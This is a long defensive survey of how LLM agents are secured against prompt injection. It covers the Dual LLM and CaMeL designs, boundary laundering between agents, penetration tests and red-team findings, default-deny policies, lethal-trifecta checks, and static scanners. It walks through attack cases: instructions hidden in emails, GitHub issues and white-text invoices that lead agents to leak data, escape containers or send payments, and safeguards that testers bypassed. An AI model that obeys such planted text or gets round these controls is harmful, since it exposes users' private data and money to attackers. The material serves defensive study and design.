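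Willison (2023) proposed the more general Dual LLM pattern in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers under names such as "summary-1" and passes only the names to the privileged model. The privileged model can then have the software display summary-1 without receiving its contents. This prevents hostile text from determining which tools are called, but the privileged model can't check the content it handles, so it can't detect, for example, that it has fetched the wrong email.

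Code-then-execute takes the same separation further. The model writes a complete program, including calls to tools and to quarantined models, before any untrusted data arrives. A program can contain conditions and loops, so it can handle more varied tasks than a fixed list of steps. The model still has to anticipate what the data might require, and hostile data can change the values that pass through the program.

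Context minimisation deals with hostile text in the user's request, which the other patterns mostly don't address. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to offer a large discount, the model turns the request into a database query, and the harness then removes the request from the context. The model writes its reply from the query results, without the demand for a discount in its context. Any legitimate details that the query left out are also lost. An instruction that ends up in the query can still do harm, so the query needs a strict format.

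### Redesigning an email assistant

One of the paper's ten case studies is an assistant with the same abilities as Meta's Email-Bot, plus access to a calendar. Each of Meta's repairs restricts one ability. The patterns are instead meant to keep all the abilities and control how text from one can influence the use of another.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to reply to an email with the information the sender wants, drawn from the user's recent messages. The sender is an attacker who has hidden instructions in the email for the assistant to gather confidential plans, forward them to another address and delete an important warning from the inbox.

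In the simplest design, one model reads the email and has all the tools, so it may obey every instruction in the email. If the user had to approve actions, an attentive one could stop the forwarding and the deletion, but the assistant might still hide the plans in its reply using invisible characters. Reviewing is even harder if the user is talking to the assistant through a watch.

Under plan-then-execute, the model fixes its steps before opening the email. The steps are to read the message, work out what the sender wants, search recent mail, draft an answer and reply to the sender. The plan contains no step for forwarding or deleting anything, so the hidden text cannot cause either. The text can still influence the search and the draft, and here the reply goes to the attacker.

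The Dual LLM pattern moves the reading and drafting to a quarantined model. The privileged model never sees the hidden text, but the draft can still contain any private data the quarantined model received. The developer therefore has to limit the data as well as the actions. The harness could restrict the search to messages the sender has already received, remove invisible characters from the draft, and ask the user before including anything from other messages. The assistant can then still do its job, and it interrupts the user only when the reply would disclose something new.

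Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little usefulness under these patterns, because incoming mail should rarely determine what the assistant does. That is plausible when the user asks a question, but less so when the user asks the assistant to do whatever a colleague's message requests, since it then has to take its instructions from the email.

### How CaMeL controls the data as well as the plan

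Google DeepMind's CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning") is the most complete system built on the Dual LLM idea, and it handles this problem of hostile data in a correct plan more systematically. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that CaMeL's designers found a flaw in his Dual LLM pattern. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model makes the right plan, but the quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address. An attacker who can alter the notes can substitute another address, and the assistant then sends the document there.

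In simplified form, the program for this task looks like this:

```
notes = read_notes()
address = quarantined_model("find Bob's address", notes)
title = quarantined_model("find the document title", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(document, address)
```

CaMeL's privileged model writes the program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and attaches tags called capabilities to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it. The interpreter also tracks which values depend on others, so it can trace the address to the untrusted notes. Before sending the email, it checks a policy. The policy might allow messages to known addresses, such as Bob's usual one, and require the user's approval for any other, such as the attacker's.

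*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes a division of labour in which an injection that reaches the quarantined model can change a value but cannot send instructions back to the privileged model. The policies are ordinary Python functions that the interpreter runs when the program calls a tool. For the email assistant, a policy could check whether the recipient is allowed to read every message that contributed to the reply.

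With this protection, an agent completes fewer tasks and uses more tokens. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports CaMeL's results on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents facing prompt injection. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded.

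*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) later found a larger loss with other models, using 112 tasks in which a coordinating agent delegates work to four specialists. Giving each agent CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average loss was 13.4 points. The tasks differ from AgentDojo's, so the larger loss doesn't show that CaMeL has become worse. Ilia Shumailov helped write both this paper and the original CaMeL paper, so he had little reason to exaggerate the loss.

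These figures may still understate the loss in practice. The researchers configured no policies on data, because their choice of policies would have affected the results. The figures therefore measure the loss from making the model write its program in advance, but not from the refusals and requests for approval that policies could add. The model also has to write code for tool results it hasn't seen, so the researchers had to document the exact format of every tool's output. They consider this a modest job that a developer does once for each set of tools.

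### Safe agents can still combine badly

A system of agents can be unsafe even when each agent has a sound design. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system from a coordinating agent, an agent that queried a database and an agent that sent notifications, all running CaMeL. They asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the applicants' details to an outside email address.

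The database agent and the coordinator handled the planted text as data, so neither changed its plan. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user. The notification agent then wrote a program that messaged Julie and emailed the details to the outsider. The researchers call this boundary laundering because text loses its untrusted label as it passes from one agent to the next.

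They also prove that the problem is general for systems in which agents call one another as tools. If any tool returns untrusted data, and the agents can pass the result of one call into another, some ordinary request will let that data shape another agent's plan. The remedy is to send instructions and data through separate channels. The receiving agent's privileged model reads only the instruction, and the interpreter blocks any tool output from entering that instruction.

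In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and never with separate channels. Every attack that got past the individual agents' defences used boundary laundering. Separating the channels lowered task success by a further 3.2 percentage points on average in the delegation tests. CaMeL stops most of the attacks in this benchmark even without separate channels, but an attacker who knows about the gap between agents could target it. A developer who chose CaMeL from a catalogue and never traced the path between agents could easily leave that gap open.

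The tests are also limited evidence of how well these defences would stop determined attackers. Narisetty and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly tested CaMeL and similar defences against fixed sets of attacks, the method that made earlier filters look much stronger than they were. They tried an adaptive attack on Progent, a related system that checks each tool call against a list of permissions. Progent had reduced the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging for defences outside the model, but the test used one small model and one hand-written attack, and it did not include CaMeL.

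Designs such as CaMeL are still useful as models improve, because CaMeL's control over the plan does not depend on the model recognising an attack. In the test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. They warn against treating this as immunity, because large adaptive tests have found successful attacks on every leading model examined.

### Whether products have adopted these designs

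According to McKerchar, no mainstream harness had adopted CaMeL or the Dual LLM pattern by May 2026. The SC Media copy of the article names Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI, and adds that no production-grade version of CaMeL existed. In October, Peters-Gill and colleagues were still evaluating CaMeL on benchmarks, which is consistent with slow adoption but does not rule out that a product adopted it after May.

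The engineering work may explain part of the delay. Narisetty and colleagues classify Dual LLM and CaMeL as designs that require rebuilding the agent, whereas Progent can sit between an existing agent and its tools. CaMeL's designers also acknowledge that somebody has to write and maintain its security policies. Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first credible protection he had seen, but he is wary of asking users to think about security policies and hopes for a version with carefully chosen defaults.

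A developer can use the simpler patterns without waiting for a harness to support CaMeL. An action-selector needs a list of permitted actions and code that keeps the results away from the model. A map-reduce agent needs separate model calls and a check on the format of their answers. The SC Media article also recommends sealed tools, in which a separate program holds the password and makes the network request in a fixed format. The agent can choose the tool and supply its inputs, but it cannot change the destination or see the password. The article found no single project that supplied the whole arrangement, so a developer would still have to put the parts together.

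### Skill, consistency and lost usefulness

Analysing a design takes more knowledge than counting its properties, and it takes time that developers may not have. The result can also depend heavily on who does the analysis, as the coding-agent example shows. A draft pull request can be risky even though it looks like a safe place for the path to end, because some companies' build systems automatically run proposed code to test it and may give it access to passwords. A developer who doesn't know this may stop at the draft instead of continuing the trace into the build system, and conclude that the blast radius is small. OpenAI's guide includes the question of what the agent can reach, but that question helps only if the developer knows that the draft is connected to the build system.

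This argument rests on how the method works and does not show how often analysts disagree in practice. Still, mistakes at the start of an analysis can defeat even a strictly enforced design. Narisetty and colleagues note that systems based on trust labels usually treat the user's input as trusted, although the user may have pasted in a stranger's text. They add that the deployed form of FIDES, a system similar to CaMeL, treats data as trusted if somebody forgets to label it.

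Supporters of analysis can reply that developers do not each have to start from scratch. A security team can model a shared tool or gateway once for others to reuse, as long as someone traces each new combination. NVIDIA's levels help the team focus on agents whose paths are hard to predict. Developers who use a design pattern also have less to analyse. For an action-selector, they have to check that no tool result returns to the model, which is easier than imagining every possible attack. Reviewers are more likely to agree on that check than on how an unrestricted agent will probably behave.

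The objection that safer designs are less useful is harder to answer for some agents. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' safest design for a coding agent, a quarantined model converts outside code and documentation into a formal description of the available functions, whose names might be limited to 30 characters. Hidden instructions would be unlikely to survive the conversion, but the coding agent would also lose the explanations and examples that programmers rely on to learn an unfamiliar library.

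McKerchar says pilot projects have failed because their agents were too constrained to be useful. OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push people towards tools with less oversight. A very strict design may therefore leave a company less safe if employees avoid it.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues answer by recommending agents built for particular applications. An invoice agent doesn't need to write its own programs or explore the web, so a pattern that prevents both may barely reduce its usefulness. The patterns can also preserve abilities that a developer relying on a count would remove, as they do for the email assistant. They are less useful for a coding agent that must read unfamiliar material and decide what to do next. The developer of such an agent depends more on narrow permissions, blocked network destinations and a person who decides whether to merge the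 code, as in OpenAI's example.

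## The case for safe defaults that ask little of developers

In 2025, a team at IBM Research tested two proprietary agent products and broke into both, although the products' makers had stricter development and review processes than most agent developers. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) conclude that securing an agent now takes more expertise than typical developers or users have. They want researchers to give developers "plug-and-play" protection, such as a hardened sandbox they can add with a simple call, instead of simply telling them to build securely.

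The first product helped programmers fix bugs reported on GitHub. When a repository's owner put a special tag on an issue, the assistant read it, searched a copy of the code and suggested a fix. The testers showed that an outsider could attack the assistant just by filing an issue. They hid instructions in formatting that GitHub doesn't display, so an owner who read the issue before tagging it would see nothing wrong, but the assistant received the raw text. The assistant could run only commands on an approved list, which its developers had based on the commands it often used in benchmark tests. Some of those commands can launch other programs, which let the testers take control of the assistant's container, an environment meant to be closed. From there they could connect to an outside server and reach cloud storage holding copies of other repositories.

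The developers had relied on the owner's approval, the command list and the company's existing cloud security. They told the testers that an owner who tags an issue consents to everything the assistant then does. The monitoring system raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

The second product was a platform for building chatbot agents. It let customers run Python code with few restrictions because its makers assumed that customers would add safeguards before putting an agent into use. The testers found no limits on outbound connections, and they found certificates and internal addresses left in the container. Stored data also persisted between runs, so one customer might have been able to read another's files.

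In both cases, the makers left safety to people who were less able to provide it. That is a strong reason to build protection into platforms, especially as users of low-code tools now build agents too, according to AWS's *Agentic security*. But two tests can't show how common such flaws are, and the second product was itself a platform. A shared sandbox would spare developers a lot of difficult work, but a flaw in it would expose every agent that relied on it.

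### NVIDIA's four recurring failures

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, spent six months testing agents that ranged from simple coding tools to always-on assistants. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (July 2026) reports that the exploitable agents usually had the same problems, whichever harness they used.

The most common problem was a lack of access control. Some agents held individual employees' credentials but answered any authorised user on the internal network, so one employee could misuse another's access. NVIDIA's remedy is to restrict each agent to named users and give it no more permissions than the person using it.

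Many agents also had a tool for running arbitrary commands. It saves developers from writing a separate tool for each job, but it lets an attacker who controls the model's output run code. NVIDIA recommends leaving it out where possible. Otherwise, the commands should run in an isolated sandbox, and the agent should be able to write files only where no other program will execute them.

The third failure was unrestricted outbound network access, which let the testers send data out and control the agent's environment directly. The remedy is to block all outbound connections except those the task needs, using controls the agent cannot change. Where such limits existed, the testers had to do everything through the agent, which made their attacks slower and less reliable.

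Finally, many agents could read passwords and access keys in plain text. Even when the network limits held, the testers could often persuade an agent to reveal these secrets in the chat. NVIDIA wants developers to keep permanent secrets away from the agent and to use a short-lived credential with narrow permissions when a task needs one.

The most common safeguard the testers met was an instruction telling the model to avoid dangerous behaviour, sometimes with a second model to judge its inputs or outputs. They regularly got past both. NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents it tested, and it promotes its own sandbox, OpenShell, as part of the solution. But the IBM team independently found weak isolation and open networks in different products. A developer could also follow the Agents Rule of Two perfectly and still make ordinary security mistakes such as leaving access open or passwords exposed.

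A platform can supply several of these controls from the start. Cisco's *Enterprise Autonomous Agents*, which advertises a security product that works with OpenShell, says that OpenShell agents start with no permissions and can use only what a policy explicitly allows. If a developer forgets to restrict the network, the agent can't connect, which is harmless and easy to notice.

### Denying tool calls by default

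AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, published guidance in September 2026 that applies the same principle to every tool call. Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of SANS hold that "the model is never the control," as Help Net Security reports in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. The model may request any action, but a separate policy engine checks each request against written rules and refuses any that they don't permit. The guidance calls this the most critical architectural pattern for securing agents. It also advises against giving any one component all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

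If a company's prompt tells an agent to show each user only the records that user may see, someone can still talk the agent into showing more. Rittenhouse and Johnson would have the company's existing access system apply the user's permissions when the agent retrieves data, so that forbidden records never enter its context. They would also have a person approve actions with serious consequences, even if the system rates them as safe with high confidence.

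AWS has a commercial interest in this advice. It sells AgentCore Policy, a service that the Cloud Security Alliance describes as letting a team start by denying everything and then allow individual tools. The SANS Institute also marks AWS's session at a related event as sponsored. However, OpenAI's guide likewise recommends enforcing limits outside the model.

*AgentKernel* (2026), which proposes an operating system for agents, argues that strong enforcement can also make agents more useful. If nothing can bypass the controls, an operator no longer has to predict how the agent will behave and can safely delegate more to it. This partly answers the complaint that secure agents can do too little. But the argument assumes that somebody has set the right limits, and a permitted action can still do harm.

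Much of the research on such controls is also far from ready for developers to install. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) compared twelve defence systems and found that eleven controlled tool use, but few offered much help with deployment, compatibility with existing software or recovery after a failure. None explicitly protected an agent's memory. Suppliers are starting to package some of the controls, as in OpenShell and AgentCore Policy.

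### Refusing to start a dangerous combination

Default deny protects a developer who forgets to write a rule, but someone still has to decide which tools to allow, and each tool may look harmless on its own. A platform can make part of that decision if it knows what each tool can do. Bernstein, a program that launches and coordinates coding agents, does this by checking for the lethal trifecta. Bernstein's *Tool capability matrix and the lethal-trifecta check* has one label for each part: private data (P), untrusted input (U) and external communication (E).

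A tool can carry any number of these labels, including none. Before starting an agent, Bernstein looks up the labels of all its tools and computes their union, K = K₁ ∪ K₂ ∪ … ∪ Kₙ, where Kᵢ is the set of labels on tool i. If K contains P, U and E, Bernstein refuses to start the agent and records which tools caused the refusal. It treats a tool with no entry in its registry as having all three labels. Ordinary code makes the decision before the agent runs, so a planted instruction can't influence it.

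Consider a coding agent with four tools, using the default labels in Bernstein's *Lethal-trifecta security model*:

| Tool | Private data | Untrusted input | External communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read files | Yes | No | No |
| Commit code locally | No | No | No |
| Post a GitHub comment | No | No | Yes |
| Fetch a GitHub issue | No | Yes | Yes |
| All four together | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With only the first three tools, the union is {P, E}, so the agent may start. Adding the fourth gives {P} ∪ ∅ ∪ {E} ∪ {U, E} = {P, U, E}, so Bernstein does not let it start.

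Removing the comment tool, which publishes text, would not lift the refusal, because the tool that fetches issues also has the external communication label. Removing the issue-fetching tool leaves {P, E}, so the agent can work on private code without reading what strangers write. Removing file access instead leaves {U, E}, so the agent can read and answer issues but can't look at the code. The developer could also split the work between two agents and control what passes between them.

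Meta proposed a more general form of this check when it published the Rule of Two. Tools would declare which of the rule's properties they involve, and each action would then succeed, fail or require approval according to the developer's policy. Meta calls this "security-by-default". *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) similarly proposes a registry that classifies each tool before an agent may use it, even if the agent discovers the tool while running.

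Because Bernstein checks for the trifecta, it covers only data theft. Its tool for deleting files has no labels, so Bernstein lets an agent that fetches issues from strangers and deletes files start, because the agent has only U and E. A platform that applied Meta's rule would also count the deletion.

### When labels are missing or wrong

MCP already has a simple labelling system. Its optional annotations describe whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy something, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with the outside world. None indicates access to private data, though GitHub and OpenAI have drafted a proposal for labels on trust and sensitivity. In a March post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project says that programs should assume the worst about a tool without annotations, but that some do so more strictly than others.

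Many tools have no annotations. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random from one common type of locally installed server. Of the 195 that started, 194 offered at least one tool. Every tool had annotations on 72 of these servers, and none did on the other 122. In total, 58.8% of the 2,766 tools had no annotations.

If a platform assumes that every unlabelled tool has all three risky properties, it will refuse any agent that uses one until somebody labels the tool. This is safe, but it gives developers a lot of labelling to do or a strong reason to turn off the check. If the platform instead assumes that unlabelled tools are harmless, it can allow the risky agents that the labels are meant to catch.

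Existing tool descriptions can also mislead whoever writes the labels. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare the descriptions of 19,200 tools with their code. They found mismatches in 9.93% of the tools, and 35% of the servers had at least one. One tool, described as converting a "local PDF file", uploaded the file to an outside service. A developer who trusted the description would label the tool as reading private data and miss the external communication. Another tool was described as asking for the user's approval before placing an order on a financial exchange, but its code placed the order immediately.

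Most mismatches were less alarming than these. About three quarters concerned what the tool did, and the most common kind was a description that overstated what the code did. The 9.93% figure therefore does not estimate how many security labels would be wrong, but it is a good reason not to trust tools' descriptions of themselves. The MCP project makes the same point about servers that give deliberately false information, and says that only network controls or a sandbox can guarantee against leaks. Running the PDF converter behind a network limit would stop its upload, regardless of its label.

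Experts can make labelling mistakes too. Bernstein counts the README of a downloaded software package as untrusted input, yet it labels its file-reading tool only as private data. An agent that reads files and pushes code to a remote repository therefore has only P and E and is allowed to start, although it could read a hostile README and publish private code. The tool for running shell commands also lacks the untrusted input label, although a shell command can download a web page. Unlike some scanners, Bernstein doesn't infer labels from a tool's code, and it acknowledges that it can't see network traffic outside the declared tools. It recommends combining the check with a sandbox and network isolation.

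### When developers switch the defaults off

Bernstein's check has three settings. The default, `enforce`, refuses to start a dangerous agent. The `warn` setting lets it start and records a warning, and `off` lets it start without one. Neither plugins nor the mode that relaxes other security rules can override a refusal. But a developer can change the setting, or edit the labels the decision depends on, because a project's own label file takes precedence over the supplied one.

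Developers will often have a reason to do so. Of the 19 coding agents for which Bernstein supplies default labels, 16 have all three, including Claude Code and Codex. Taken literally, the check would refuse all 16, whatever extra tools they had, until somebody narrowed their access and labels. Bernstein suggests using `warn` while a team learns an unfamiliar set of tools and `enforce` for production. That is reasonable, but a team under pressure to release may never switch to `enforce`.

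The MCP project reports that developers of autonomous agents treat confirmation prompts as friction and prefer sandboxes, which favours defaults that work in the background. It also reports that about 17% of users enable GitHub's read-only mode. Many of the others presumably need write access, but the figure still suggests that a safeguard people have to turn on will leave many agents unprotected.

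Complicated settings can weaken protection by accident. Eykholt and colleagues reviewed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as it stood in February 2026. Its permissions applied at several levels, from the whole system down to single tools, with complex rules about which level took precedence. A user could easily write a policy that passed an audit but permitted something unintended. The main session also ran outside a sandbox by default, with the user's privileges, so in theory a planted instruction could make the agent disable its own protections.

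A platform can reduce these problems by keeping its settings where the agent can't edit them and by requiring someone outside the development team to approve exceptions. Bernstein at least records the combination of capabilities even when the check is off, so a security team can find the exceptions later.

### What developers must still understand

A platform can detect that a tool reads files, but it can't determine from the tool alone whether those files contain published documentation or salaries. Bernstein's check ignores the inputs to each call, so it treats a comment on a public issue the same as one on a private issue. The MCP project also notes that "external" may mean outside the company's network or outside the user's computer, depending on where the server runs.

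The company's existing permissions supply some of the missing information, as Rittenhouse and Johnson suggest, but they mostly record who may read something, not where it may be sent. In the GitHub demonstration, the agent opened only repositories that its user was allowed to open.

*AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) shows how much more a platform can do with detailed information. The system refuses forbidden combinations within a session and issues a short-lived permit for each approved call. Much like CaMeL, it also checks where important inputs came from, so it rejects a payment if the recipient's name appears only in untrusted content. In single runs of two benchmarks, no attack succeeded against an agent using GPT-5.4.

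This protection requires somebody to specify which sources to trust, which inputs to check and which actions each task needs. Suresh and Gao acknowledge that their system can't make up for a wrongly trusted source or a policy that allows too much. Their checking program detected conflicting restrictions in the banking policy that made a capability impossible to obtain.

Developers still need to know which data and actions matter in their own system, and who can put text into it. If they write a new tool, they need to know that a web request can send data out, or they may label the tool wrongly. They don't need to know how to attack a model, but they need to accept, as AWS advises, that a model can't reliably separate instructions from data.

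This knowledge matters most when the platform rejects a design. In the four-tool example, a developer who doesn't understand why fetching an issue counts as external communication may delete the comment tool, get the same rejection, and change the setting to `warn`. With that understanding, the developer could instead remove the agent's file access or divide the work.

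## The case for scanning agent designs before release

Bernstein's check relies on someone having labelled each tool correctly. A static scanner, which is a program that inspects an agent's code, settings or instructions without running the agent, can work out much of the information in those labels. Supporters of scanning point out that developers forget rules, skip analyses and keep changing their agents, but a scanner can repeat the same inspection after every change.

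The number of possible tool combinations is another reason to use a program. Invariant Labs (2025) notes that a thorough check has to cover every possible set of an agent's tools. The 27 tools in GitHub's earlier example form more than 134 million sets. A reviewer can't check them all, but a program given a description of what each tool does can search directly for dangerous sets. It is also fast enough to run whenever a developer submits a change, and it can block the release if it finds a serious problem.

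### How Agent Audit inspects an agent

*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a free scanner with 57 rules for agents written mainly in Python. The scanner first finds the agent's tools. Frameworks for building agents, such as LangChain and CrewAI, have developers mark each tool in the code, and the scanner recognises 12 kinds of marker. It also reads the settings files where programs such as Claude Desktop and Cursor list their MCP servers.

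Next, the scanner looks for places where outside data can enter a function, including the function's inputs, the model's output and data from web requests. It then traces the data through the function to see whether it reaches a dangerous operation, such as running a command or querying a database. Suppose a calculator tool takes text from the model and evaluates it as Python code. A planted instruction could make the model pass the tool a harmful program instead of a sum. Agent Audit would report the path from the tool's input to the line that evaluates it.

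Other rules check the settings for problems such as overly broad access to files, servers from unverified sources and missing sandboxes. The scanner also searches for passwords and access keys that developers have left in files.

Agent Audit gives each finding a confidence score. A finding inside a tool starts at 0.90 and one in ordinary code at 0.55, because a tool is more likely to receive text from the model. The scanner treats a finding as a reason to block at 0.92 or above, a warning from 0.60 and information from 0.30, and hides anything lower. If the function checks or cleans the data first, the scanner multiplies the score by 0.20. This alone would reduce a tool's finding from 0.90 to 0.18 and remove it from the report.

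The reduction prevents many false alarms, but it can also hide real flaws. One of the checks that triggers the reduction only confirms an input's type, for example that it is text. An attacker's instructions are also text, so they would pass this check.

### Agent Audit's accuracy

Zhang and colleagues tested Agent Audit on 22 samples containing 42 known flaws. It found 40 of them and raised six false alarms. Two general-purpose code scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, raised no false alarms but missed most of the flaws. Semgrep found 10 of the 42, and Bandit found 11 of the 37 it was scored on. Agent Audit's false alarms came from safe MCP settings, and the two flaws it missed were in a sample outside the Python code it mainly covers.

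The researchers wrote both the rules and the test, so a high score is unsurprising. In *AgentLens*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran Agent Audit on two large open-source projects. They confirmed three of its findings as real vulnerabilities in Aider, a coding agent, and none in Langflow, a visual tool for building agents. Many of the others were false alarms, such as dummy access keys in test files. Their own system, which also runs the agent to confirm each suspected flaw, found eight vulnerabilities in Aider and 11 in Langflow.

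Lv and colleagues had a rival product to promote, and some settings are worth tightening even if nobody can demonstrate an attack. But Agent Audit did much worse on large working projects than on the 22 selected samples, and the large projects are a better guide to what a developer will experience.

Agent Audit also follows data only within a single function, so it could find the calculator's flaw but not the GitHub leak, which passed through several tools that each worked as intended. Finding that kind of risk requires scanning how the tools could work together.

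### Toxic flows between tools

Invariant Labs, which carried out the GitHub demonstration, released a method for this in July 2025, shortly after the security company Snyk announced it was buying the firm. Snyk's *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) explains that the scanner first maps the sequences in which an agent could use its tools, recording which tools return untrusted content, expose sensitive data or can send data out. The scanner then identifies and scores the sequences that would cause a security violation, which Invariant calls toxic flows. MCP-scan, which performs this analysis, looks for MCP servers already installed on the developer's computer.

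Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* defines two kinds of toxic flow. One is the data leak flow, in which an agent's tools supply the three capabilities of the lethal trifecta. In an example from Snyk, an agent reads tickets in the work-tracking system Jira, opens local files and sends web requests.

A destructive flow needs only untrusted content and a tool that can do irreversible harm, such as deleting a file or sending money. This rule would catch the agent that reads issues from strangers and can delete files, which Bernstein allows to start.

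Neither company gave a detection rate when it announced the method. *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026), from the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, calls the method a primary technique for finding unsafe paths in agents. But in April Thoughtworks still listed it under "Assess", its category for techniques worth exploring.

### Scanning a treasury agent twice

In a talk published by Conffab, a speaker from raxIT, a company that sells security analysis for agents, demonstrated a scan of an agent that pays invoices. An attacker had hidden instructions in an invoice in white text. The unprotected agent sent $50,000 to the attacker's wallet and emailed customers' data to an outside address. The scan used fixed rules to inspect the agent's code and found the whole trifecta in one module:

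| Capability | Where the scan found it |
|---|---|
| Untrusted content | An invoice's memo field, and a source note in market data |
| Private data | Tools that read customer records, the treasury balance and the wallet |
| External communication | Tools that send email, create payouts and make cryptocurrency payments |

One dangerous path runs from the invoice's memo field through the customer records to the email tool. The path from the memo to a payment is also a destructive flow by Invariant's definitions, and it needs no private data.

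The agent has to read invoices and pay them, so the developer can't remove either ability. The speaker's fix uses the Dual LLM pattern, in which a separate model with no tools reads the invoice for the main one.

Under the same rule, a second scan would still report the trifecta, because the source note in the market data also reaches the main model. A developer thinking only about the poisoned invoice could easily miss this route. If the separate model also reads the market data, the main model no longer receives any text written by outsiders, and the next scan should find no trifecta.

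The payment could still go to the wrong person, because an attacker can put their own wallet address on the invoice, much as an attacker can change Bob's address in the CaMeL example. A scan that only looks for the three capabilities would miss this, but one that traced the address would show that it comes from the invoice. The developer could then fix the design by taking the address from the supplier's existing record.

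### Working out what each tool really does

These scans depend on correct labels, and the mismatches that Shi and colleagues found make tools' own descriptions a poor source of labels. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) tested Cisco's scanner for MCP servers, which uses a language model to judge tools by their descriptions. The scanner missed 95 of 130 vulnerable servers and flagged 32 of 130 servers with no known vulnerabilities of the kind tested, often because a legitimate tool sounded powerful.

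*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) ran Cisco's scanner offline in a test that included servers the researchers had tampered with. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the malicious sessions and 16.3% of the harmless ones, so its warnings barely helped to tell them apart in that test. Both papers promote other methods, but they found the same weakness in different tests.

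In *ACaM*, Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026) instead work out each tool's capabilities from its code. Their team includes some of the IBM researchers who broke into the two agent products. They explain the method with a small agent that has two tools. One fetches news using a secret access key, which it also saves in memory that the tools share. The other sends the user's preferences to a server by sending everything in that memory. Each tool looks harmless alone, but together they send the key to a server that doesn't need it.

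ACaM first lists the tools and the channels through which data can pass, such as files, network connections and shared memory. It labels each channel Public, Internal or Secret. Fixed rules suggest one label and a language model may suggest another, and ACaM keeps the more sensitive of the two:

L = max(L_rules, L_model)

A mistake by the model can therefore make data look more sensitive than it is, but never less.

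In the example, the access key starts as Secret and the shared memory as Internal. When the news tool saves the key, ACaM raises the memory's label to Secret. It then sees the preferences tool read the memory and send it out, and reports this path:

access key → news tool → shared memory → preferences tool → outside server

The developer can fix the agent by keeping the key inside the news tool. A second scan would then find only the language setting in the shared memory, and the path would disappear.

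ACaM traces planted instructions separately from secrets. Text from a public web page has the lowest sensitivity label, so if it were mixed with a secret, the result would be labeled only Secret, which would hide that a stranger wrote part of it. The separate trace records whether outside text can reach the model. In the example, it would still report the headlines after the developer fixed the leak.

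### How well code tracing works

Santra and colleagues labelled the capabilities of 24 agents by hand and compared ACaM's results with their labels. ACaM scored 0.983 on F1, which has a maximum of 1 and falls with both missed and false findings. A language model working alone scored 0.814, even when the researchers took the best of 12 set-ups for each agent.

They also planted leaks in 14 of these agents. The language models could usually identify the secret and where it got out, but they failed to give the full route 40% of the time, compared with 7% for ACaM. This matters because a developer fixing the leak has to know where to break the route.

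The team created these tests itself, so its results on unmodified agents are more informative. In 43 public agents, ACaM found 123 paths that could expose credentials or let an attacker run code. The researchers confirmed by hand that every path existed in the code, and they built working attacks for ten of the more serious ones. Two of these attacks used a tampered file to run code while the agent was starting up, before the model had made any decision, so a safer model would not have helped.

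ACaM analyses only Python and can't analyse the code of a tool that runs on someone else's server. It marks code it can't resolve as unknown and leaves the developer to investigate. The programming language can greatly affect what a static scanner detects. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026), another static scanner detected both vulnerable Python servers in a test but none of the seven vulnerable JavaScript servers. Running the servers in a sandbox exposed the vulnerabilities in all nine.

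### Asking an AI to review the design

AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP01 Integrate AI-powered vulnerability scanning across the development lifecycle* recommends having an AI system review architecture documents and product specifications before code is written, when code scanners can't yet help and changes are easiest to make. The security team writes down its requirements, such as which data an agent may access, and the AI compares each design with them.

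A pattern-matching scanner looks for known kinds of fault, while an AI reviewer can also take into account what the agent is for. In the treasury example, a pattern can identify a tool that reads customer records, but an AI reviewer could flag that an agent that pays invoices has no clear need for them. AWS gives the example of permissions that go wrong when one agent delegates work to another, which a rule for detecting database attacks would not catch. AWS also recommends a second round of AI checks that tries to disprove each finding before a person sees it.

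AWS recommends its own product for this work and gives no accuracy figures. Tests of language models on code suggest some caution. Lv and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 by itself three times on OpenClaw, which had 20 known vulnerabilities. The model found none in the first run and two in each of the others, while their full system found 15. A newer model might do better, and reviewing a design is a different task from finding flaws in code.

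A design review also can't find what the document leaves out. A specification may mention the support agent's product lookup but not that it can send data out, so the team still needs to scan the finished code.

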